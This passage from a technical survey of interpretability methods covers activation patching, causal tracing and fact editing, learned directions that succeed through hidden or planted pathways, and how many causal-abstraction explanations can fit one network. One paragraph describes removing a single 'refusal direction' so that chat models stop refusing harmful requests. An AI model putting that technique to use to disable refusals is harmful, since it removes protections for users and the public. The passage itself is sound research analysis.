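$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\, m(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})) - m(x) \,\right] \neq 0$$

This shows that changing the activation in this way affects this measure on these prompts. It doesn't by itself show that the activation represents a particular property, that no other component could play the same role, or that the effect would be similar on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues accordingly describe circuit discovery as providing evidence of the chosen ablation's effect, but not yet of a unique location for the behaviour.

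Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the qualifications matter in practice. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with other reasonable methods. The original method had given a score of 87 per cent, but others gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one.

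Part of the difference in scores came from how the ablation was done. Wang and colleagues had described specific connections between heads, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads outside it. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent. They find this concerning because this ablation is the closest test of the original hypothesis. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from a single corrupted prompt rather than an average over many.

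The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $1.75/2.05$, or 85 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average 288 per cent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave much higher scores.

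The score also varied with the prompts. It was consistently higher when the sentence mentioned the two people in one order than in the other, and it reached tens of thousands of per cent on some individual prompts. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences it was meant to explain.

Better experiments may not reveal which method is correct, because Miller and colleagues found that the right circuit can depend on the method even when the algorithm is known. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled directly from a program. At each position, it outputs the share of earlier characters that are an "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information and breaks the output, which suggests that the connection belongs to the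 circuit, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't.

Both results are correct because they measure different things. Ablation to zero shows what the model needs to do the whole task, while replacement shows what it needs to respond to differences between inputs. In the names task, a circuit found by zero ablation would include whatever makes the model expect a name, whereas replacing activations with averages preserves that expectation and tests only how the model picks the right name. A claim to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour is incomplete unless the researcher specifies whether it covers the whole task or only the response to differences between inputs.

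Several tests that agree support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, that a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and that the effects carry over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. If an unrelated patch has the same effect, the original result may only show that the model is easy to disturb. A real circuit can still fail the ablation test if the model has a backup for it.

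### Patching and ablating directions

A model may spread one variable over many neurons, so patching any single neuron will mix part of it with other information. Distributed alignment search looks for a combination of neurons that can be swapped as a unit. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. The researcher first proposes an algorithm with named variables. The search then learns an invertible matrix $W$ that rewrites the activations $h$ in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable of interest. A matrix $D$ selects those coordinates, and the swap is

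$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,W h^{\text{target}} + D\,W h^{\text{source}}\right]$$

The researcher uses $W$ to convert the activations from two prompts into new coordinates, copies the selected coordinates from the source to the target, and converts the result back. The proposed algorithm predicts what the model should answer after each swap. Training adjusts $W$ to make those answers more likely while the model's weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps on which the model gives the predicted answer.

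Take again the network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it adds the first two before the third. Let the target be 1 + 2 + 3 and the source 6 + 3 + 8. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the target's first sum, 3, with the source's, 9, should give 9 + 3 = 12. Suppose two neurons hold the first two numbers, so the target activations are (1, 2) and the source activations are (6, 3). Swapping only the first neuron gives 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 and swapping only the second gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so neither swap gives the predicted 12.

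If the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the two neurons, the target becomes (3, −1) and the source becomes (9, 3). Copying the sum gives (9, −1), which converts back to (4, 5). The network then outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is the correct result for the swap.

However, these neurons only hold the original numbers, and the network might later add all three at once. The successful swap shows that the rest of the network responds to the two neurons as if only their sum mattered, which is true of any correct adder. It doesn't show that the network computes the sum as a separate step. High accuracy on new swaps excludes many wrong hypotheses, but a researcher who wants to know the order of the steps would also have to look for a place in the network that holds the sum but not the separate numbers. Swaps can also produce combinations of activations that no ordinary prompt would.

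The 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that removing one direction from the residual stream largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction roughly tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it roughly tests whether it is sufficient. Together, the results show that the direction affects refusal, so they are much stronger evidence of causation than a probe that predicts refusals.

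The word "mediated" implies the stronger claim that the harmfulness of a request affects refusal through this direction. To test that, researchers would set the direction's value on a harmless request to its value on a matched harmful one, then compare the indirect effect with the total effect. Adding a fixed amount instead may push the value higher than any harmful request would. Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions, and Zhao and colleagues found a separate harmfulness direction, so the "single direction" looks less simple.

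Removing one direction may also leave the same information elsewhere in the activations. Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, a method that addresses this problem. The researcher trains a probe for a property, removes the direction it uses, trains a new probe on what remains and repeats this until no linear probe can detect the property. If the model's performance then falls, the model probably used that information. If performance doesn't change, this is stronger evidence that the model didn't need the information than the same result after removing a single direction, though the model might still extract the property in a non-linear way.

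### Locating a fact and editing it

People often want to find the cause of a behaviour so that they can change it. Causal tracing, a form of patching, was supposed to help with this. For example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. ROME, a method for rewriting facts in a model's weights, edits a layer chosen using the average results of such tests.

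Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where editing works in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. For each fact, they calculated the restored share at several layers and then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, such as a wrong location for a city. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with a high restored share.

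The tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the restored share and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit has to restore the true answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success to some extent on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

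The relationship may be weak partly because there were few failed edits to predict. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. But these scores also mean that edits succeeded at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

Tracing and editing can favor different layers because they are different interventions. Tracing restores an activation that the model computed from the clean prompt. An edit changes the weights so that a layer adds something new to the residual stream. Suppose a layer normally adds 0.5 to the score for "Seattle", and the other layers together add 6. Restoring that layer alone brings back little of the answer. But if an edit makes the same layer add 10 to the score for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", wherever it stores the original fact. So an engineer choosing a layer to edit has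 to compare edits at different layers, and a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

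## Interventions that succeed by a route the model does not normally use

ROME can rewrite a fact at layers where tracing finds little sign of it, and patching can mislead in a similar way. A patch may change a model's answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts and still misrepresent how the model normally reaches that answer. This can happen when the patched activation lies outside the natural distribution, the range of activations the model produces on ordinary inputs. Later layers still compute something from such an activation, but may use neurons or attention patterns that no ordinary prompt would activate.

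Patching an activation can change a model's output even if the activation doesn't play the same part when nobody intervenes. Similarly, a car with a flat battery will start if someone pushes it and lets the clutch out, but drivers don't normally start it that way. The patch's effect is real and may be all an engineer needs to control the model, but researchers usually want to know what the activation does without the intervention.

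### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. The third carries the number.

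Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third unit, which stores the number, still holds 1, although the patch looks as if it had found where the number is stored. The two inputs give different values in the disconnected first unit, and that difference sets the size of the edit. The patch is fat-handed because the edit changes the output entirely through the dormant second unit, which has nothing to do with the stored number.

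Makelov and colleagues found a similar case on the names task, where GPT-2 small has to keep track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to learn two directions for this information, one in a feedforward block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and one in the residual stream just after that block. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

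| Place | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feedforward block, the patch lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The block turns the activity of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of that activity are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned.

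They suggest that ROME's edits can work in the same way. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated the edits with changes along a single direction in a feedforward block. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the changes had almost no effect. An edit could therefore succeed at a layer that plays no role in recalling the fact.

These results could also mean that the block contains two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other, so that patching one of them reveals a real but hidden contribution. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible as an account of what the model learned. They expect to find such a direction in nearly every feedforward block between two communicating components, and it would be strange for all those blocks to compute something only to cancel it.

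### Whether these cases are illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that the geometry behind these cases will be common but reject the word "illusion". The activations that inputs produce can have components in directions that later weights map to zero, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

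They demonstrate this with the third unit of the copying network, which carries the number. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which the output weights ignore, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the second part alone raises it only to 1.8. The test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2 therefore makes this genuine direction look like an illusion.

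The same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction that combines the first two units, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. That ranking depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, both directions give an output of 5 and the test doesn't distinguish them. Either way, the test fails in the copying network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the axes makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix neurons inside a block with the residual stream outside it, so the distinction is more meaningful.

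Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The learned direction in GPT-2's feedforward block made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. When they replicated the experiment, they got about 4 per cent for the block and 70 per cent for the residual stream, and they interpret the 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the other measure would record a fall of about 50 per cent, though the model's answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

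The low rate shows that the direction gives little control over the answer, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a much larger effect than the activation that contains it. Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to an experiment on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only return the answer it was trained to return. The experiment on names avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and templates.

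Wu and colleagues say they would treat well-supported cases as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". This is compatible with most of what Makelov and colleagues found. GPT-2 has a route by which the block could change the answer, but the results for the whole activation suggest that the model doesn't use that route on these sentences.

### How patches leave the natural distribution

A patch can produce an unnatural activation even when every number in it is normal. Grant and colleagues give the example of a model whose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

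$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

This is about 41 per cent further out than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that at least one swap of coordinates will produce a point outside the natural set, unless the set already contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The only convex shapes that contain every combination are boxes aligned with the axes.

They also measured the effect in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They altered activations by adding the average difference between two conditions, by rebuilding the activations with a sparse autoencoder, and by distributed alignment search. With all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

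Distance alone doesn't make an intervention misleading. If the next layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds something $v$ that the matrix ignores, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and everything that depends on this product stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for most claims. They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention.

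Their example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero. Each unit outputs zero unless its own weighted sum is positive. There are two natural inputs of each class, and the edit adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activations:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
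| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit moves both class B inputs into class A, as intended. The first input changes class through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second changes class through unit 1, which a natural class A input also uses. The two edited activations are equally far from the natural class A activations, so we can't tell from distance which one used the hidden pathway through unit 3.

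An edit may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class and a context signal. After the edit to the first class B input, a signal just above 0.75 can push the network into the third class, which normally never happens with a signal below 1. A researcher who tested the edit only with weaker signals would not notice this effect.

To reduce these risks, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty to distributed alignment search that pushes each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the hypothesised variables. In a model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations without reducing accuracy. But the penalty discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for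 telling the two apart.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

To judge a method for detecting hidden pathways, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by adding pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet".

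Each planted unit reads the activations $x$ at the last position along a direction $u$ and computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where the threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model answers them as before, but an intervention can push $u \cdot x$ over the threshold. Suppose the highest natural value is 4 and the threshold is 4.2. A patch that raises the value to 5 gives the unit an activity of 0.8, which then favours one of the answers.

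Liu and Chen built four families of pathways. Three of them produce unusual activity in individual units: one activates a new unit, one drives a single existing neuron beyond its normal range, and one drives 64 existing neurons beyond theirs. The fourth acts through 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual, as with the point $(r, r)$ outside the disc.

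The study ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. Switching off the planted pathways made it possible to check whether each success depended on them. If a patch changed "he" to "she" but the answer went back to "he" with the pathways off, the patch counted as a success by the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen first tested whether the distance between the patched activation and natural ones could identify such successes. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and, using local PCA, the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. On the pronoun task, the AUROC for both measures was between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, where 0.5 is chance. Successes through planted pathways were thus usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen think this is likely because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking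 change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the measure wouldn't give a reliable detector, because its AUROC on the verb task ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

They had more success with a test of what happens after the patch. It reruns the patched model while holding each later feedforward neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If $m$ is the patched model's margin in favour of its answer, and $m_c$ is the margin for that same answer with the neurons held in range, the score is

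$$\frac{\max(0,\; m - m_c)}{\text{typical margin on natural prompts}}$$

For example, if the margin falls from 3 to 0.5 and the typical margin is 2, the score is 1.25. A high score means that the decision depended on neurons outside their normal range. A variant of the test first moves each layer's activations towards natural combinations, so it can in principle also detect the fourth family. On the pronoun task, the AUROCs for successes by the wrong mechanism were:

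| Model | Local PCA distance, all families | Range test, three visible families | Range test, in-range family | Variant, in-range family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The high scores for the visible families are less impressive than they look. Liu and Chen determined the right answers by switching the pathway off, and holding a newly added unit at its natural value of zero does almost the same thing. They therefore treat these families as a basic check and the in-range family as the real test. On the in-range family, the variant did better on the verb task, at 0.75 to 0.90, but no method reliably beat chance on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

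### Learned directions and hidden pathways

Liu and Chen also trained distributed alignment search on models that contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task, with the three visible families, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of the learned directions' successes. On the verb task, where the natural signal is strong, that share was at most about 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 17 to 76 per cent in the larger models. The search rewards a direction for producing the predicted answer by any route, so it learns directions that use a planted pathway if that is easier.

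They then stopped the search from using the parts of the activations most likely to carry the real signal. The search still succeeded in roughly 8 to 26 per cent of pronoun cases, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore poor evidence about the model's usual mechanism, unless the researcher has tested for other routes.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped the unrestricted search. On pronouns, again with the visible families, the share of its successes that ran mainly through planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while its success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

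These experiments show what a search will do when an easy hidden route exists, but not how often such routes exist in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore applied the range test to unmodified models. They counted a success as suspect if holding the neurons in range removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard patches and learned directions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B.

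The restricted search gave a different result in Qwen2.5-7B. On the verb task, about 30 per cent of its successes were suspect when it was barred from only one or four of the main components of the activations (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of these came from patches at the last token, where patching the whole activation produced no suspect cases. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm that the model used an abnormal route. Holding neurons in range can also make later layers compensate, which distorts the score. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes was suspect when the search was barred from one component, probably because it found more of the genuine signal elsewhere.

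The low rates for standard interventions are good evidence against only one kind of hidden route. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes in the visible families but at most 2.6 per cent in the in-range family, which relies on unusual combinations of normal-looking neurons. At that rate, even if 30 per cent of all successes had relied on such combinations, the criterion would have flagged fewer than 0.8 per cent of the total. It also misses routes that run through attention, because it examines only feedforward neurons at the last position.

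### Comparing a part with the whole activation

In the GPT-2 feedforward block, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. Copying the whole activation from one run to another involves no training, so its effect is a reference for how much the model itself passes on at that location.

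A part can exceed the whole because the remaining parts may push the output back. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let $w$ describe how sensitive the output is to each number. For small changes, the effects of patching the whole activation and of patching along a direction $d$ of length one are

$$\text{whole} = w \cdot \Delta, \qquad \text{part} = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

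If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of about 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of about −0.21. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This halfway direction has the same form as the one made of a disconnected and a dormant part.

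Tanyel and Ayvaz compared patching a direction learned by distributed alignment search with patching the whole activation at 18,221 places in six unmodified models with up to a billion parameters. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. In one film review, patching the whole activation at the word "cherished" in a middle layer moved the answer about 9 per cent of the way from positive to negative, while patching the learned direction moved it 86 per cent. Nearly all of the difference disappeared when they held the attention weights fixed.

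Most of the excess came from how they trained the directions. The usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, the resulting effects were close to it. Untrained directions computed as the difference between two averages, which is how researchers usually obtain refusal directions, also had effects close to that of the whole activation.

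The 4,300 places are compatible with the low rates that Liu and Chen found. Liu and Chen counted only interventions that changed the answer, while half of the effects at the 4,300 places were no more than about 4 per cent of the effect of changing the whole input. Their test also does not cover routes through attention, and holding attention fixed removed three-quarters of the total effect at these places.

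Comparing the effect of patching along a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation isn't enough to show whether the direction is faithful. Patching along the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, at 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent. In the copying network, patching along the misleading direction changes the output from 1 to 5, just as patching all three units does. To tell these two patches apart, a researcher has to look at the second unit, which is zero on every ordinary input and 2 after the misleading patch.

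## How many explanations fit the same evidence

Even a patch that follows a model's usual route may not show which algorithm the model runs. A network that adds three numbers might compute $(a+b)+c$ or $a+(b+c)$, and correct totals fit both. The theory of causal abstraction distinguishes such algorithms by interventions. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, and so explains what the network computes, if changing the algorithm's variables always gives the same outputs as changing the matching activations.

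To test the first algorithm, a researcher must map some of the network's activations to the variable $S = a+b$ and then swap those activations between runs. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the swap replaces the base's sum of 3 with the source's sum of 9, so the network should output $9 + 3 = 12$.

This swap doesn't distinguish the two algorithms. Each source number is three more than the base number it replaces, so copying any two of them raises the total by six. If the activations held $b+c$, the network would output $1 + 11$, which is also 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, copying $a+b$ gives 13 and copying $b+c$ gives 16. Researchers therefore run many different swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

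Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state a general condition, which in slightly different notation is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after a change $i$, $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching change, and $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. They offer this condition as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a particular computation. The translation may first use a reversible function to rewrite the activations in new coordinates, and then assign groups of coordinates to variables. The condition doesn't specify which functions a researcher may use, and the number of algorithms that fit the same network depends largely on that choice.

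### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in 1988 and 1992. If a computation requires only some mapping from a system's states to the steps of the computation, then almost any object carries out almost any computation. A common reply was that the mapping must also respect causes and effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that for neural networks this requirement isn't enough. Their theorem has five assumptions:

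1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of texts.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
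5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that performs the same task matches the network perfectly, provided that the map can be as complex as necessary.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The inputs are countable, so the activations they produce are too, while the real numbers are uncountable. The map can therefore encode each activation as a unique number in every new coordinate. The coordinate assigned to $a+b$ then identifies the whole input, which determines the value of $a+b$.

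Swapping this coordinate puts the code for (4, 5, 6) next to the code for (1, 2, 3). No input produces that combination, so the map can match it with any unused activations. The algorithm predicts 12, so the map matches it with activations that make the rest of the network output 12. Under the exact form of the third assumption, there are uncountably many such activations, which is enough because only countably many combinations need them. The same construction works for $a+(b+c)$. All the successes come from the map, which is in effect a list of the right answers. Sutter and colleagues themselves call it an extreme form of overfitting.

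The theorem depends on its second assumption, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Suppose one layer of an adder holds only $a+b$ and $c$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) then produce the same activations at that layer, which violates the assumption. No map can make the network behave like $a+(b+c)$ there, because that algorithm depends on whether $a$ is 1 or 2, and the layer no longer holds that information. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that computes an intermediate result and discards the rest. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep all their inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored, and they argue that this is close to true of networks in practice.

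### Matching algorithms to untrained models

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They compared linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, with non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. In the first task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer "yes" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The main algorithm compared the items within each pair and then checked whether the two results agreed.

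With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps dropped substantially in the network's third layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who had tried only linear maps could easily have taken the drop as a discovery about where the network keeps the two comparisons. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

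In the second task, the one with Mary and John, a language model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on the untrained versions of all the models. The untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the maps themselves must have learned the task.

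Two results make the problem less serious. Accuracy was low when the test used names absent from the map's training data, so the map had apparently learned what to do with particular names. And in the first task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item never got above about 50 per cent accuracy with any map, probably because the maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This was true for the copying algorithm, but empty matches for the other algorithms were easy enough to find.

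### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. One justification is that each part of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later parts can easily use whatever a linear map can read. Training results also support the restriction. The largest Pythia model learned the names task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100 per cent only at the end. Comparison with an untrained network, which researchers also use to check probes, would therefore have shown that the non-linear result was uninformative and supported the linear one.

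But some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of an activation vector gives the symbol and its magnitude gives the position. A linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, though researchers who use only linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

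Linear maps can also link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows. More expressive maps made this more likely. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, too, linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly.

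Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't turn their intuition into a formal argument. They compare the problem to an old dispute about probes, where a more powerful probe finds more information but is also more likely to have learned the task itself. Researchers never agreed on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and the same choice now arises for maps.

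### Restricting the changes that count as evidence

Geiger and colleagues also discuss limiting which changes to a network may count as interventions. They describe a circuit for comparing two pairs of items. One unit checks whether the first pair matches. A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four items, so no unit represents whether the second pair matches. Yet we can define that missing variable as "the two units agree". Under this definition, the circuit meets the condition for causal abstraction, so the algorithm that checks each pair separately counts as a description of it.

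The match relies on unusual interventions. Setting the first unit to "different" doesn't by itself make the circuit behave as if the first pair differed, because the answer doesn't depend on that unit. We also have to rewire the second unit so that it outputs "yes" exactly when the second pair differs, regardless of the first pair. The circuit implements the algorithm if rewiring counts as an intervention, but not if only overwriting a unit's value does. It seems better to say that the circuit doesn't implement the algorithm, because the algorithm wrongly predicts that changing the first unit will change the answer.

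A ban on rewiring doesn't block the theorem, because the swaps in its proof only overwrite values, and they use only values that the network computes on some input, possibly after other swaps. A stricter rule would accept a swap only if some input produces the whole resulting set of activations. This would block the proof, which relies on activations that no input produces. The adder with a layer for $a+b$ and $c$ would still pass, because copying 9 into the base run gives the same activations at that layer as the input (4, 5, 3). But real networks rarely separate variables this cleanly. Grant and colleagues found that standard interventions usually move activations away from natural ones, so the rule would also exclude many informative experiments.

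Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map, since even a contrived map gives a researcher control over the outputs. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs, and one based on a contrived map is unlikely to do so. For example, if a model has an algorithm for judging whether a price lies between two limits, the same variables should work when the price is in Canadian dollars instead of Turkish lira. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's answers on changed versions of a task.

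The low accuracy on new names supports this approach. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences that used familiar names, so a researcher who didn't change the names would have missed the problem.

### Counting the rivals

The theorem shows that rival explanations exist if maps can be complicated. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many there are when the networks are tiny and the explanations simple. They trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of logic gates do this, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. On the input (1, 1), for example, "A or B" in the first formula is true, while both parts of the second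 are false.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subset of one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

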